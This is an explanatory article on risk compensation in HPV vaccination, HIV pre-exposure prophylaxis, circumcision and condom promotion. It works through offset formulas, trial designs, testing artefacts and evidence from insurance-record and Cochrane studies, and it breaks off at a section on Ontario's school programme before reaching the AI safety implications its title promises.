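# Risk Compensation in HPV Vaccination, HIV Prevention and Condom Promotion, and What It Implies for AI Safety Gains

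## What is risk compensation, and why was it expected in sexual health?

Risk compensation occurs when people take more risks because they are, or feel, better protected. The term comes from road safety. A driver with good brakes may follow the car ahead more closely, and a cyclist may ride faster in a helmet. James Hedlund, who surveyed the idea in a lecture to an injury-prevention conference in 2000, spoke of people who "use up" added safety by taking more risks. In sexual health, risk compensation became a standing objection to new ways of preventing infection. Critics argue that people given a vaccine, a pill, an operation or a condom will have more partners or take fewer precautions, until little of the protection is left.

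How much of a safety measure's expected benefit remains depends on the offset, the share that riskier behaviour cancels. The traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans gave a formula for this in his 1991 book chapter *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*. The actual change in safety equals (1 + f) times the change engineers would expect if nobody altered their behaviour, where f is the users' response. The offset is f with its sign reversed. When f is 0, the whole benefit remains. Between 0 and −1, the offset is partial and the measure helps less than expected. At −1, the offset is complete and the measure doesn't change safety. Below −1, the offset is more than complete and the measure leaves people less safe than before. Evans also allowed for values above 0, where safety improves more than expected, since fastening a seat belt might remind a driver that they could crash.

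In a 1976 experiment by Evans and Herman, drivers waiting to cross in front of an oncoming car gained half a second of safety margin when their own car accelerated faster. They then accepted shorter gaps, which used up 0.37 seconds and offset about three-quarters of the gain. Evans thought an f of exactly zero, meaning no behavioral response, was almost impossible for anything as visible as a belt or a helmet, but he considered this of no practical importance because what matters is the size of the response.

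### Risk homeostasis and the quarrel over the word

A stronger theory holds that the offset is always complete in the end. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), Gerald Wilde proposed that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on how much risk its members are willing to accept. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) describes the mechanism. People compare the risk they perceive with the risk they accept in exchange for speed, pleasure or convenience, and they adjust their caution until the two match, much as a thermostat adjusts the heating to reach a set temperature. Under this theory, better equipment improves safety only temporarily, and a lasting gain requires people to accept less risk.

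The encyclopaedia illustrates the theory with a cigarette half as deadly as the ordinary kind. Smokers respond by smoking twice as much, so their risk of death stays the same. Some non-smokers also take up the safer cigarette, so deaths from smoking rise, but people cut down on other unhealthy habits and total deaths stay about the same. This makes the theory hard to test, because if homeostasis applies only to the sum of all the risks in a person's life, almost any offset to a single measure would fit. Data on one vaccine can refute a complete offset for that vaccine without refuting this broad version of the theory. The broad version is also of little help in predicting what the vaccine will do.

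Much of the disagreement in the medical literature arises because writers use one term for both ideas. *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (2020), an analysis in the medical journal *BMJ*, notes that some writers equate risk compensation with homeostasis, while others mean any change in risk behaviour, whether or not it cancels the benefit. The analysis proposes judging the matter by average outcomes in a population, such as cycling injuries after a helmet law, and ends by calling for the whole theory to be abandoned. Yet it concedes that a protective behaviour may weaken other precautions in some people, and that partial compensation may occur on the roads. It is confident only in rejecting an offset large enough to leave a population worse off.

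*Questioning risk compensation* (von Schreeb, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) also uses the strong reading. This study of men taking HIV-prevention pills around Copenhagen defines risk compensation as behaviour that completely counterbalances any reduction in risk. Almost any prevention programme that works refutes that claim. The study's evidence also bears on the weaker claim, because infections began to rise before the men started the pills, so the pills cannot have caused that rise.

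Quaife, MacGregor and colleagues (2020), in *Risk compensation and STI incidence in PrEP programmes*, defend the weaker claim. They count any increase in risky behaviour that follows from a lower perception of risk, and they find evidence for it. Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019), in *Give PrEP a chance*, object that this mistakes a change in behaviour for compensation, which should appear as a loss of effectiveness. The two papers could therefore accept the same data and still disagree about whether compensation had occurred. The weaker sense is more useful because it lets researchers measure how much harm the behaviour does instead of settling that by definition. Rojas Castro and colleagues also separate compensation from disinhibition, which many writers confuse with it. Disinhibited people stop caring about a danger, as a drunk person might, whereas people who compensate still care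 but have concluded that the danger is smaller.

### The four measures

Human papillomavirus (HPV) is a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical and other cancers. Vaccination works best before a person's first sexual contact, so health services offer it in early adolescence. Vaccination at that age prevents nearly all infections with the HPV types the vaccine targets, but it does not protect against HIV, chlamydia, gonorrhoea, syphilis or pregnancy.

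Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is antiviral medicine that people without HIV take, usually as a daily pill, to prevent infection. Von Schreeb and colleagues put its effectiveness above 99%. It is less effective under ordinary conditions because people miss doses or stop taking it. In PROUD, an English trial that offered PrEP to men at high risk, HIV infections fell by 86%, according to *Economic evaluation of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis* (Ong, Desai and colleagues, 2017). PrEP does not protect against other sexually transmitted infections (STIs), chiefly chlamydia, gonorrhoea and syphilis.

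In the first of three randomised trials, male circumcision lowered men's risk of acquiring HIV during sex with women by roughly 60%. Investigators halted all three trials early because the benefit was already clear. Kalichman, Eaton and Pinkerton (2007) write in *Circumcision for HIV Prevention* that circumcision probably also gives some protection against other STIs, but they knew of no evidence that it makes a man who already has HIV less likely to pass it on.

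Condoms offer the broadest protection, since they block HIV, most other STIs and pregnancy, but they depend on consistent use. Cassell, Halperin and colleagues (2006) observed in *Risk compensation* that consistent use lowers the transmission of HIV and several other infections, whereas occasional use protects very little. The other measures require one operation, a short course of injections or a daily pill, but two people must decide to use a condom each time they have sex.

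### Who predicted riskier behaviour, and why

The worry predates all of these measures except condoms and circumcision. Rojas Castro and colleagues trace it from the contraceptive pill in the 1950s and syphilis treatment in the 1960s and 1970s through to needle exchange and the morning-after pill. In their view, it has always had as much to do with moral judgement and the control of sexual behaviour as with epidemiology. The theoretical backing came from the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 claim that car safety standards had not reduced road deaths.

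Richens, Imrie and Copas applied the road comparison to HIV prevention in "Condoms and seat belts", a 2000 article in *The Lancet*. The Swedish physician Stephan Rössner summarised it for Swedish doctors that year in *Vad har kondomer och bilbälten gemensamt?* ("What do condoms and seat belts have in common?"). He called risky behaviour a balancing act and gave the example of gay men who protected themselves less once they knew that HIV treatment had improved.

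Religious critics of condom promotion took up the argument. Catholic Exchange's *The BBC's Method of HIV/AIDS Prevention* reported that the *Lancet* article had found that condom campaigns made the epidemic worse by giving users a false sense of security. Dale O'Leary's *Condoms and Africa*, in The Boston Pilot, quotes a more guarded claim, apparently from the same article, that vigorous promotion could increase unprotected sex if it unintentionally encouraged more sexual activity. O'Leary was defending Pope Benedict XVI, who had said on a visit to Africa that promoting condoms might aggravate the AIDS problem. She argued that campaigns that make sex look safe encourage people to have several partners, and that condom use slips after a few months while the partners remain. Only the first of these effects is risk compensation. The second is a decline in protection, which would do harm even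 if nobody had changed their behaviour because they felt safe.

*Reducing Risk, Increasing AIDS*, published in First Things, made a similar argument. The objection also had political weight in the United States. *Condoms and prevention of HIV*, a medical editorial defending condoms, describes a growing "abstinence only" movement that questioned their place in the US government's foreign aid programme. Some parents and conservative groups later had a related fear that vaccinating a girl of eleven or twelve against HPV would amount to giving her permission to have sex. This reasoning assumes that she reads the injection as a message about what adults expect of her, whether or not she weighs the danger of cervical cancer.

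Cassell and colleagues worked on HIV prevention at the United States Agency for International Development and wrote as the first circumcision results were raising hopes. They argued by analogy that risk compensation could reduce the benefits of the new technologies, which they did not oppose. Seat belts protect people in a crash, but in some countries belt use had not clearly lowered road deaths. Studies had linked sunscreen to more melanoma, through longer hours in the sun. Condom promotion had worked where sex work drove the epidemic but had achieved much less where HIV had spread through the general population.

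Their most direct evidence came from HIV treatment. A meta-analysis had found no significant difference in unprotected sex between people receiving treatment and people who were not. But people who believed that treatment made transmission less likely had significantly more risky sex, whether or not they had HIV. This fits the theory that people respond to the risk they perceive, but the direction of cause is uncertain. Rojas Castro and colleagues note that condomless sex can come first, as when people adopt a comforting belief about something they already do. *Impact of universal testing and treatment on sexual risk behaviour* describes the later meta-analyses as mixed, with some support for an effect of belief in high-risk groups and little sign of compensation among people living with HIV.

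Cassell and colleagues wanted programmes to tell people plainly that no method removes the risk, and to keep encouraging them to change their behaviour, above all to have fewer partners. They did not conclude that health services should hold the new methods back. They were especially concerned about people who hear of a new method and become less careful without ever receiving it.

Others made the prediction more forcefully. In *Risk Compensation in HIV Prevention*, Eaton and Kalichman derived it from risk homeostasis theory, reasoning that prevention technologies lower perceived risk and so should increase risk-taking. Kalichman and colleagues added an argument about men's motives for circumcision. They suggested that many men would want the operation because they disliked condoms or wanted more partners, and they found it difficult to imagine a public message that would persuade men both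 to be circumcised and to keep using condoms.

Drug regulators took risk compensation seriously without predicting that it would happen. In a 2012 draft on PrEP, *Reflection paper on the non-clinical and clinical development*, the European Medicines Agency pointed out that placebo-controlled trials cannot detect risk compensation because participants do not know whether they have the real drug. The agency therefore proposed that every application include a risk management plan covering the effect on public health. In July of that year, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first PrEP drug, Truvada, for use in combination with safer sex. In a statement quoted by the magazine POZ, the FDA said Truvada was "not a substitute for safer-sex practices". The FDA's *Truvada for PrEP Fact Sheet* lists the conditions of approval, including training materials for prescribers and the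 collection of data on use in practice.

When asked about riskier behaviour, an FDA official said that condom use had risen during the studies, according to *FDA approves landmark HIV prevention pill*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. This did not answer the European objection, because the approval rested mainly on placebo-controlled trials, whose participants had no reason to feel protected.

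### How much extra risk cancels the protection?

Suppose that a person has n exposures in a year, each with a small probability p of infection. The risk over the year is then close to n × p. A measure with protection e lowers the probability per exposure to p(1 − e). If behaviour changes so that exposures rise by a proportion k, their number becomes n(1 + k). Multiplying the two and dividing by the original risk gives:

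remaining risk = (1 − e)(1 + k)

The protection is exactly cancelled when this equals 1, which happens at the break-even increase:

break-even k = e / (1 − e)

Without any change in behaviour, the measure would remove a share e of the original risk. The extra exposure puts back k(1 − e). The offset is the second quantity as a share of the first:

offset = k(1 − e) / e

Ong and colleagues used this calculation to model PrEP for 5,000 men at high risk of HIV in England. They took 64% as a cautious value for effectiveness and assumed that riskier behaviour would raise HIV incidence by 20%, a figure they called arbitrary. The remaining risk is 0.36 × 1.20, or 43.2% of the original. At their estimated rate of 3.3 infections per 100 men a year, the group would have about 165 infections in a year without PrEP. PrEP would prevent about 106 of these if behaviour didn't change and about 94 if it became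 riskier, so the riskier behaviour would offset about 11% of the benefit. Exposure would have to rise by about 178%, to nearly three times its former level, to cancel the benefit entirely.

An offset of that size can still matter to whoever pays for PrEP. In the 64% scenario, PrEP cost £23,500 for each additional year of life in full health. That is close enough to the £20,000 cost-effectiveness threshold that a modest loss of benefit could decide whether PrEP meets it. At 86% effectiveness, with the same 20% rise, PrEP saved money.

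| Protection (e) | Example | Remaining risk if exposure rises 20% | Offset | Break-even increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | The half-as-deadly cigarette | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| 60% | Circumcision | 48% | 13% | 150% |
| 64% | PrEP, cautious value | 43.2% | 11% | 178% |
| 86% | PrEP, PROUD trial | 16.8% | 3% | 614% |
| 99% | PrEP, high estimate | 1.2% | 0.2% | 9,900% |

The break-even increase in exposure rises steeply as protection approaches 100%. At 99% protection, users would need a hundred times their former exposure to cancel the benefit, which is hardly possible for anyone who already had condomless sex regularly. Risk homeostasis, which can be a serious prediction for a measure that halves the risk, is therefore close to absurd for one that nearly eliminates it.

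With 60% protection, men could cancel the benefit of circumcision by using condoms less, so the forecast is not absurd. Kalichman and colleagues cite a survey in which 73% of South African men aged 15 to 24 had used a condom the last time they had sex. If condoms protected perfectly and that figure held for every act, 27 acts in 100 would carry risk. Giving up condoms altogether would raise this to 100, an increase of 270%, well past the break-even point of 150%. Circumcision would bring these men no benefit if their condom use fell from 73% to about a third. The economic model that Kalichman and colleagues criticised was based on a much smaller change, a 25% rise in risky behaviour, which lowers effective protection from 60% to 50%.

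The break-even formula assumes that the risk of infection is small. Where exposure is so heavy that most people would eventually become infected anyway, a 60% cut in the risk per act prevents far fewer than 60% of infections, though the break-even increase in exposure hardly changes. The formula also assumes that each additional exposure is no more dangerous than the old ones. Kacelnik and Kacelnik (2021), in *Behavioral risk compensation and the efficacy of nonpharmacological interventions*, show why this matters with a model of face masks that uses invented but plausible values. A mask cuts the risk at any given distance by 30%, but the wearer moves from 1.5 metres away to half that distance. The risk more than doubles, because infection is much more likely at close range. The equivalent in sexual health would be switching to partners who are more likely to have HIV.

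Finally, the formula holds only if unprotected people do not change their behaviour. If a fifth of men are circumcised, with 60% protection, and all men began at equal risk, infections among all men fall by 12%, before counting any effect on onward transmission. A 14% rise in exposure across all men would cancel this reduction. *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings* reports a similar pattern in full epidemic models. Riskier behaviour confined to circumcised men and their partners has only a small effect on the benefit to the population, whereas a rise among all adults reduces it substantially. These results support Cassell and colleagues' concern about unprotected people becoming less cautious.

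### Spillover harm

The concern about risk compensation changed as prevention methods improved. Gafos, Horne and colleagues (2018), in *The Context of Sexual Risk Behaviour*, recall that the early concern was about partly effective methods such as circumcision, because less condom use might lead to more HIV. Once researchers were confident that PrEP worked, the concern shifted to other STIs and their growing drug resistance.

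These are spillover harms, which come from riskier behaviour but fall outside what the protective measure covers. The formula leaves them out because e describes protection against one disease. PrEP has an e of zero against syphilis, so the remaining risk is 1 + k, and any increase in risky behaviour raises it above its original level. If condomless sex rises by 20% and nothing else changes, a man whose HIV risk has fallen to 43.2% of its former level has 120% of his former risk of syphilis. Combining these two figures requires more than k and e. It requires a judgement about how many cases of a curable infection are as bad as one case of a lifelong one. It also depends on how common each infection was to begin with, since a 20% rise in something rare may matter less than a small rise in something common.

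Some spillover also increases HIV transmission. Kalichman and colleagues cite estimates that other STIs make HIV transmission two to five times as likely, so a model that leaves them out overstates the number of HIV infections prevented. Other harm falls on people who never had the protection. If a circumcised man with HIV stops using condoms, his partners' risk goes up and his circumcision does nothing to offset it. Kalichman and colleagues therefore warned that circumcision might reduce new infections among men in the short term but increase them among women, which would then raise men's risk from their partners.

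## How can a study tell whether protection changed behaviour?

Calculating an offset requires a value for k, the rise in risky exposure that the protection causes. Comparing protected people with unprotected people can give the wrong value, because the two groups often differ for other reasons. Mesner, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Does Not Increase Gonorrhea and Chlamydia Incidence*, followed 397 young Black and Hispanic men in Los Angeles. Men already taking PrEP at the start reported an average of 8.2 condomless partners in the previous six months, against 3.3 for the rest. This comparison alone cannot show whether PrEP made men less careful or whether men with many partners were more likely to ask for it.

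Self-selection of this kind can have a very large effect. In PROUD, the English PrEP trial, some men had to wait a year for the pills. *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* (Dunn and Glidden, 2015) reports that their HIV rate while waiting was 9.0 per 100 person-years, against a national estimate of 1.34 for men who have sex with men and attend sexual health clinics. PrEP cannot explain that gap, because the men did not yet have it. Eligibility rules add to the effect. In Denmark, a man could qualify for PrEP if he had recently had condomless sex with more than one man, or had recently had an STI.

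Cautious people can also be more likely to choose protection. *Changes in (risk) behavior and HPV knowledge among Dutch girls*, a survey of 2,989 girls aged 16 and 17, found that vaccinated girls were more likely to be sexually active and less likely to use condoms with a steady partner, but also had slightly fewer lifetime partners and used contraception more often.

Comparing the same people before and after they start PrEP removes the differences between people, but the timing of enrolment can still bias the result. If people enrol during an unusually risky period, their behaviour will tend to return to its usual level whether or not the pill affects it, an effect called regression toward the mean. In a summary of the iPrEx trial of PrEP for the Guttmacher Institute, London gives this effect and the loss of riskier participants as possible reasons why reported risk fell during the trial.

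The result can change considerably depending on which period before protection is used as the baseline. von Schreeb and colleagues found that the STI rate among Danish men on PrEP was 1.35 times their earlier rate, after adjusting for age and testing. When they excluded the six months before each man started PrEP, the ratio rose to 1.91. Including those months makes the baseline too high, because a recent infection was one way to qualify for the programme, but excluding them makes it too low. The researchers expect the true value to lie between the two ratios.

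### Why placebo-controlled trials cannot settle the question

A placebo-controlled trial solves the selection problem by assigning the drug at random. Nobody knows which pill they have, so both groups should behave alike, and any difference in infections should come from the drug. This makes it the best way to test whether a drug works, but it also makes risk compensation hard to study. Dunn and Glidden point out that neither comparing the groups nor following one group over time can detect risk compensation.

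Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects*, give the argument in algebra. Let p be the probability of receiving the drug, which investigators announce to participants, and let b(p) be the change in behaviour that this prospect produces. Let τ equal 1 for someone on the drug and 0 for someone on placebo. The health outcome Y is then:

Y = α + τE_T + b(p)E_B + τb(p)E_I + error

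Here α is the baseline outcome, E_T is the effect of the drug alone, E_B is the effect of the behaviour alone, and E_I is the extra effect of the two together. Both groups have heard the same p, so on average b(p) is the same in each. Subtracting the placebo result from the drug result leaves:

E_T + b(p)E_I

The term b(p)E_B cancels out, so the drug would look just as protective relative to placebo even if everyone in the trial had taken more risks.

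Looking at one group over time does not help much either, because participants know that they may have a placebo and that nobody has yet shown the drug to work. Researchers must also give them condoms, counselling and STI treatment. *Sexual behaviour, changes in sexual behaviour and associated factors among women*, from Tanzania, reports that most HIV prevention trials give every group a trial product, so researchers cannot tell how taking part affects behaviour.

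The European Medicines Agency considered blinding essential to a sound PrEP trial, even though it warned that a blinded trial cannot detect risk compensation. Its draft separates the relative reduction in risk, which a trial can measure, from the absolute reduction, which depends on how much risk users take. The agency recommended that trials record pregnancies and STIs, but comparing these between blinded groups would not reveal risk compensation either, because any change in behaviour would be similar in both groups.

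Researchers have tried to address this problem in two ways. The iPrEx team compared participants who guessed they were on the drug with those who guessed they were on placebo. Dunn and Glidden object that a guess is not certain knowledge, and 1,429 participants did not guess. NEJM Journal Watch describes another approach, used with couples in Kenya and Uganda in which one partner had HIV. Researchers compared the couples' behaviour in the 12 months before and after the release of results showing that PrEP worked. This comparison assumes that nothing else changed their behaviour around that time.

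Chassang and colleagues propose a trial that randomises twice. Investigators first randomly assign people to a high or a low probability of treatment and tell them which, then randomly assign them to drug or placebo at that probability. Comparing the two placebo groups isolates the effect of expecting protection. In six existing antidepressant trials, fewer people dropped out when the chance of real treatment was higher, on both drug and placebo. This evidence is only suggestive, because the trials were separate and had different patients. A PrEP version would now be hard to justify, since some participants at high risk of HIV would take a placebo while believing that they were probably protected.

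### Designs in which people know they are protected

A deferred-start trial randomly assigns participants to receive protection immediately or later. PROUD gave PrEP to 275 men immediately and to 269 after a year. *Do Women Using Long-Acting Reversible Contraception Reduce Condom Use* proposes the same design for long-acting contraceptives and cites the circumcision trials as a precedent. All participants have volunteered, so self-selection affects both groups equally. They also know whether they have the protection.

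The design assumes that people who are waiting behave as they would have done without the trial. But they might obtain the pills elsewhere, or take more care because they expect to be protected soon. The comparison also ends when the wait does, so it misses slower changes. It is largely too late to run such a trial for PrEP. Von Schreeb and colleagues describe an ideal trial that would give some men the full programme and others only the screening and counselling, but they consider it indefensible now that PrEP is known to work. Dunn and Glidden add that the PrEP trials excluded men who always used condoms, whose condom use could fall the most.

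Where researchers cannot withhold protection, they can randomise an invitation to receive it. Toh, Lépine and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, assigned 500 women in Dakar to immediate or delayed referral for PrEP. Among the women they later interviewed and analysed, 45.6% of those with immediate referral were taking it, against 11.1% of the others. In its simplest form, the calculation divides the difference in behaviour by this difference in uptake:

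effect of PrEP = difference in condom use / difference in PrEP use

Suppose condom use had been 5 percentage points lower in the group referred first. Dividing by 0.345 would imply a fall of about 14 points among women who took PrEP because of the referral. This holds only if the referral affects condom use through PrEP alone. If the visit also brings free condoms and advice, the estimate mixes their effect with PrEP's. With a 34.5-point difference in uptake, the design also needs about eight times as many participants to detect a given effect of PrEP as it would if everyone followed their assignment.

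Without randomisation, researchers can use difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. They subtract the change among unprotected people from the change among protected people. The groups can differ permanently, but the method assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without protection. This assumption can fail. In Denmark, infections among men who were about to start PrEP began rising 10 to 20 weeks beforehand, so their trend already differed from that of other men.

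The result can also depend on whether the study compares absolute or relative changes. Suppose infections rise from 4 to 9 per 1,000 among vaccinated girls and from 2 to 7 per 1,000 among unvaccinated girls (invented figures). Both rates rise by 5 per 1,000, so the difference-in-differences is zero, but the vaccinated rate slightly more than doubles while the unvaccinated rate more than triples. Researchers have used the difference-in-differences design with US insurance records to study HPV vaccination.

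A cut-off date can provide a more convincing comparison. Ontario's school HPV vaccination programme was open to girls born at the start of 1994 but not to those born at the end of 1993. Smith, Kaufman and Strumpf used this rule in a regression discontinuity design. The probability of vaccination jumps at the cut-off, so pregnancies and STIs should jump there too if vaccination changes behaviour, and otherwise continue smoothly. Parents did not time births around a future vaccine, so girls born just either side of the cut-off should otherwise be similar.

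In Ontario, girls born in December and January are not quite similar, because a new school year group also begins with January births. Medical News Today reported that girls born between January and March had consistently higher risks than girls born later in the year. Simply comparing December with January births could therefore attribute to the vaccine a difference that recurs every year. Researchers have to remove this pattern, for instance by measuring the difference between December and January births at year-ends when eligibility did not change. Only 51% of eligible girls received all three doses, so the effect of eligibility understates the effect of vaccination, much as the effect of referral does in Dakar.

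All of these comparisons can miss the effect that worried Cassell and colleagues, in which unprotected people also become less careful. Risk-taking then rises in both groups, and the difference between them does not include the shared increase.

### What should researchers measure?

Asking people about sex is cheap and covers the behaviour of interest, but the answers may be wrong. More than a quarter of PROUD participants said the questionnaires made it difficult to report their sexual behaviour accurately, according to *Acceptability of an open-label wait-listed trial design*. These men's risk depended on a partner's HIV status and viral load as well as on condom use.

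Giguère, Béhanzin and colleagues (2019), in *PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers*, checked such answers against vaginal swabs from 255 women in Benin. Swabs can detect prostate-specific antigen, a protein in semen, for up to two days after exposure, and male DNA for up to 14 days. At the first visit, 17% of the women reported no unprotected sex in the last two days but tested positive for the protein. Over the first year, the share reporting unprotected sex in the last two days fell from 27% to 18%, but the share testing positive for the protein did not change significantly. Based on interviews alone, the women would have seemed to be becoming more careful.

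Over two years, reported unprotected sex in the last 14 days fell by about half. That trend was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for dropout, and most participants did not stay for the full two years. STIs also fell, but the project treated them free of charge, so the fall may not reflect more condom use.

Biological markers cover only a few days, and they cannot show whether a partner was a client or a boyfriend, or whether a condom slipped or was never used. Women who know about the test might avoid unprotected sex before a visit, so the Benin team did not reveal its purpose until the end. Male DNA cannot be used as a marker in men because their own cells contain it.

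Researchers can also check self-reports by asking indirectly. In Dakar, some women received a list of statements that included one about condom use, and others received the same list without it. Each woman reported only how many statements were true. The difference between the average counts gives the share using condoms without revealing any woman's answer. In the group waiting for PrEP, this share was about 15.5 percentage points lower than in direct questioning. Misreporting distorts a comparison between groups only if one group misreports more, but women who have just had PrEP counselling might well overstate their condom use more than others.

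Medical records of pregnancies don't depend on people answering questions accurately, but they miss sex between men, and pregnancies also depend on contraception. Vaccinated Dutch girls used more contraception, so they could have had more sex without having more pregnancies. STIs are closer to the harm that matters, but the number of recorded infections depends on how often people get tested.

### How more testing produces more infections

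In an invented example, 200 infections occur every year in a group of men. Fifty cause symptoms and are promptly diagnosed. The other 150 cause no symptoms and clear up by themselves after six months. A yearly test detects only half of these silent infections, because each lasts half a year, while a test every three months detects them all.

| | Yearly test | Test every three months |
|---|---|---|
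| True infections | 200 | 200 |
| Found through symptoms | 50 | 50 |
| Found through routine testing | 75 | 150 |
| Total found | 125 | 200 |

Recorded infections rise by 60% although the men's behaviour and true infection rate have not changed. PrEP programmes produce this kind of shift because users typically need a check-up every three months.

*Sexually transmitted infections among pre-exposure prophylaxis users in a Swedish multi-centre cohort* (Herder, Månsson and colleagues, 2025) found that recorded chlamydia and gonorrhoea infections among 199 men rose by 56% after they enrolled for PrEP, while testing rose by 75%. The share of positive tests fell only slightly, from 23.6% to 21.2%. This suggests that testing explains much, but perhaps not all, of the increase. Routine tests of men without symptoms should find fewer infections per test than tests prompted by symptoms or a recent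 risk, so a nearly constant share could hide some real increase.

Statistical adjustment for testing can also overcorrect. In the Danish data, the unadjusted STI ratio was 2.15, and adjusting for testing and age lowered it to 1.35. For genital gonorrhoea, the adjusted ratio was 0.66, an apparent fall. Von Schreeb and colleagues suspect that this is too low, because genital gonorrhoea usually causes symptoms and extra screening finds few additional cases.

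Testing everyone on the same schedule is better, as researchers did every three months in *A Prospective Incidence Study on Sexually Transmitted Infections and HIV in Men* and every six months in Los Angeles. But the Los Angeles men on PrEP had more than twice the odds of also getting tested elsewhere. The study's own test would miss any infection that another clinic had already found and cured, which could make PrEP users look less exposed to infection than they were.

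### What can a study rule out?

A result of "no significant difference" means that chance could plausibly account for the difference observed, so behaviour may still have changed. A small study may have little power, meaning a low probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. Toh and colleagues calculated that their trial had only 24% power to detect an effect of PrEP on condom use with the last client, after delays, dropout and low uptake had weakened it.

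For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation gives the number of infections needed for a 90% chance of ruling out a rise by a factor R, if the true rates are equal:

infections needed ≈ 42 / (ln R)²

A study needs about 844 infections to rule out a 25% rise, and about 4,600 to rule out a 10% rise. Dunn and Glidden cite 844 for a trial comparing two HIV prevention drugs. Such a trial would need to follow about 19,000 people for two years because HIV infections are uncommon. At the STI rate among Danish PrEP users, 844 infections would occur in little more than 1,000 person-years. This helps explain why researchers use STIs despite the testing problem, although repeated infections in the same men provide less information than infections in different men.

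The confidence interval shows which effects remain plausible. In Los Angeles, the rate of new gonorrhoea and chlamydia infections on PrEP was 0.75 times the rate off it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 1.27. The data are compatible with anything from a 55% fall to a 27% rise, so "Does Not Increase" in the paper's title is too strong. The men also reported about 2.5 more condomless partners per six months while on PrEP.

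Even so, the interval rules out a large offset against HIV, if these infections are a fair guide to HIV exposure. With k at 0.27 and PrEP at 86% effectiveness, the offset is 0.27 × 0.14 / 0.86, or about 4%. For a measure with 60% effectiveness, the same rise would give an offset of 18%. A 27% rise in gonorrhoea and chlamydia would all be spillover harm.

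## Did HPV vaccination make young people's sexual behaviour riskier?

HPV vaccination seems to have changed young people's sexual behaviour very little. The two largest studies found no clear rise in other STIs among vaccinated girls, and the one that also counted pregnancies found no clear rise there, though a modest increase remains possible. A few smaller studies found that vaccinated girls had started having sex earlier or used condoms less. Those differences probably have more to do with which girls got vaccinated, or which girls the researchers compared them with, than with the vaccine.

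Parents' fear that HPV vaccination might lead to riskier sex affects how many girls get the vaccine. *Changes in (risk) behavior and HPV knowledge among Dutch girls* cites surveys in which 16% to 26% of parents had this worry. Only 3% to 6% of parents in the United Kingdom gave it as a reason for refusing the vaccine.

### The 2025 Cochrane review

In November 2025, Cochrane published a systematic review, *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes* (Henschke, Bergman and colleagues, 2025). It covered 225 studies, six of which dealt with sexual activity. Before starting, the reviewers searched social media for people's fears about the vaccine and found that promiscuity was one of them. They concluded that vaccination probably does not increase sexual activity, which the six studies measured mainly through STIs.

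The reviewers rated their certainty in this conclusion as moderate, the second-highest of four grades. They lowered the rating by one grade because of weaknesses in the studies' methods. Four of the six studies had a serious risk of bias and two had a critical risk, mainly because vaccinated and unvaccinated girls may have differed in ways the researchers did not account for.

Judging by the participant counts, two studies supply more than 99% of the roughly 472,000 people behind the review's conclusion. *Incidence of sexually transmitted infections after human papillomavirus vaccination among adolescent females* (Jena, Goldman and Seabury, 2015) used American insurance records. *Effect of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination on clinical indicators of sexual behaviour* (Smith, Kaufman and colleagues, 2014) used health records from Ontario. The review apparently classes the first as a cross-sectional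 study and the second as a simple before-and-after comparison. Both designs are stronger than those labels suggest, because the American researchers followed girls from before vaccination to after it and the Canadian researchers used a birth-date cut-off.

The three cohort studies in the review had only 1,968 participants between them and add very little evidence. One estimate puts the STI risk of vaccinated participants at 0.68 times that of the unvaccinated, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 7.71. Another puts it at 0.90 times, with an interval from 0.09 to 9.07. Both results are compatible with vaccinated people having less than a tenth of the risk of unvaccinated people, or more than seven times the risk. Intervals are this wide when only a handful of people in a study have an infection.

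Researchers have sometimes treated small studies as more reassuring than they are. Smith and colleagues discuss an earlier American study by Bednarczyk and colleagues, which other papers often cite as evidence that vaccination has no effect. That study followed 1,398 girls and found that pregnancies, STIs and related medical visits were 1.29 times as common among the vaccinated, with a confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.80. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the direction critics predicted.

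### American insurance records

Jena and colleagues studied girls aged 12 to 18 who had health insurance between 2005 and 2010. They counted how many vaccinated girls had a medical claim for chlamydia, gonorrhoea, herpes, syphilis or HIV in the year before vaccination and in the year after. For comparison, they made the same count over the same period among unvaccinated girls of the same age.

| | Girls | With an STI in the year before | With an STI in the year after | Rise per 1,000 | After ÷ before |
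|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 21,610 | 94 (4.3 per 1,000) | 147 (6.8 per 1,000) | 2.5 | 1.56 |
| Unvaccinated | 186,501 | 522 (2.8 per 1,000) | 781 (4.2 per 1,000) | 1.4 | 1.50 |

In the year before vaccination, when the vaccine could not have influenced them, the vaccinated girls already had an STI rate 1.55 times that of unvaccinated girls. In the year after, their rate was 1.62 times as high, so the later gap alone does not show that the vaccine raised it.

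The difference-in-differences calculation tests whether the gap grew. In relative terms it hardly did, since 1.56 divided by 1.50 is 1.04. The researchers' own estimate, an odds ratio, was 1.05, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.38. The results were similar for girls aged 12 to 14, girls aged 15 to 18 and girls who were using contraception when they were vaccinated.

In absolute terms, the gap did grow. Infections rose by 2.5 per 1,000 among vaccinated girls and by 1.4 per 1,000 among unvaccinated girls, a difference of about 1.1 per 1,000, or 23 girls in the whole vaccinated group. This difference could still be due to chance, because treating the four counts as independent gives a rough interval from 0.4 fewer to 2.5 more infected girls per 1,000.

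The relative comparison is probably fairer. STIs become more common through the teenage years because more girls start having sex, and the same proportional increase adds more infections in a group that starts with a higher rate. But the records don't show whether rates in both groups would have risen by the same proportion without the vaccine. They also include only infections that a doctor diagnosed, so if girls who came in for the vaccine were then tested more often, the comparison would exaggerate any harm.

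The interval extends to a 38% rise in STIs, which would be a substantial spillover harm. Follow-up also lasted only one year, so the records show little about whether a girl vaccinated at 12 behaves differently at 16.

### Ontario's school programme

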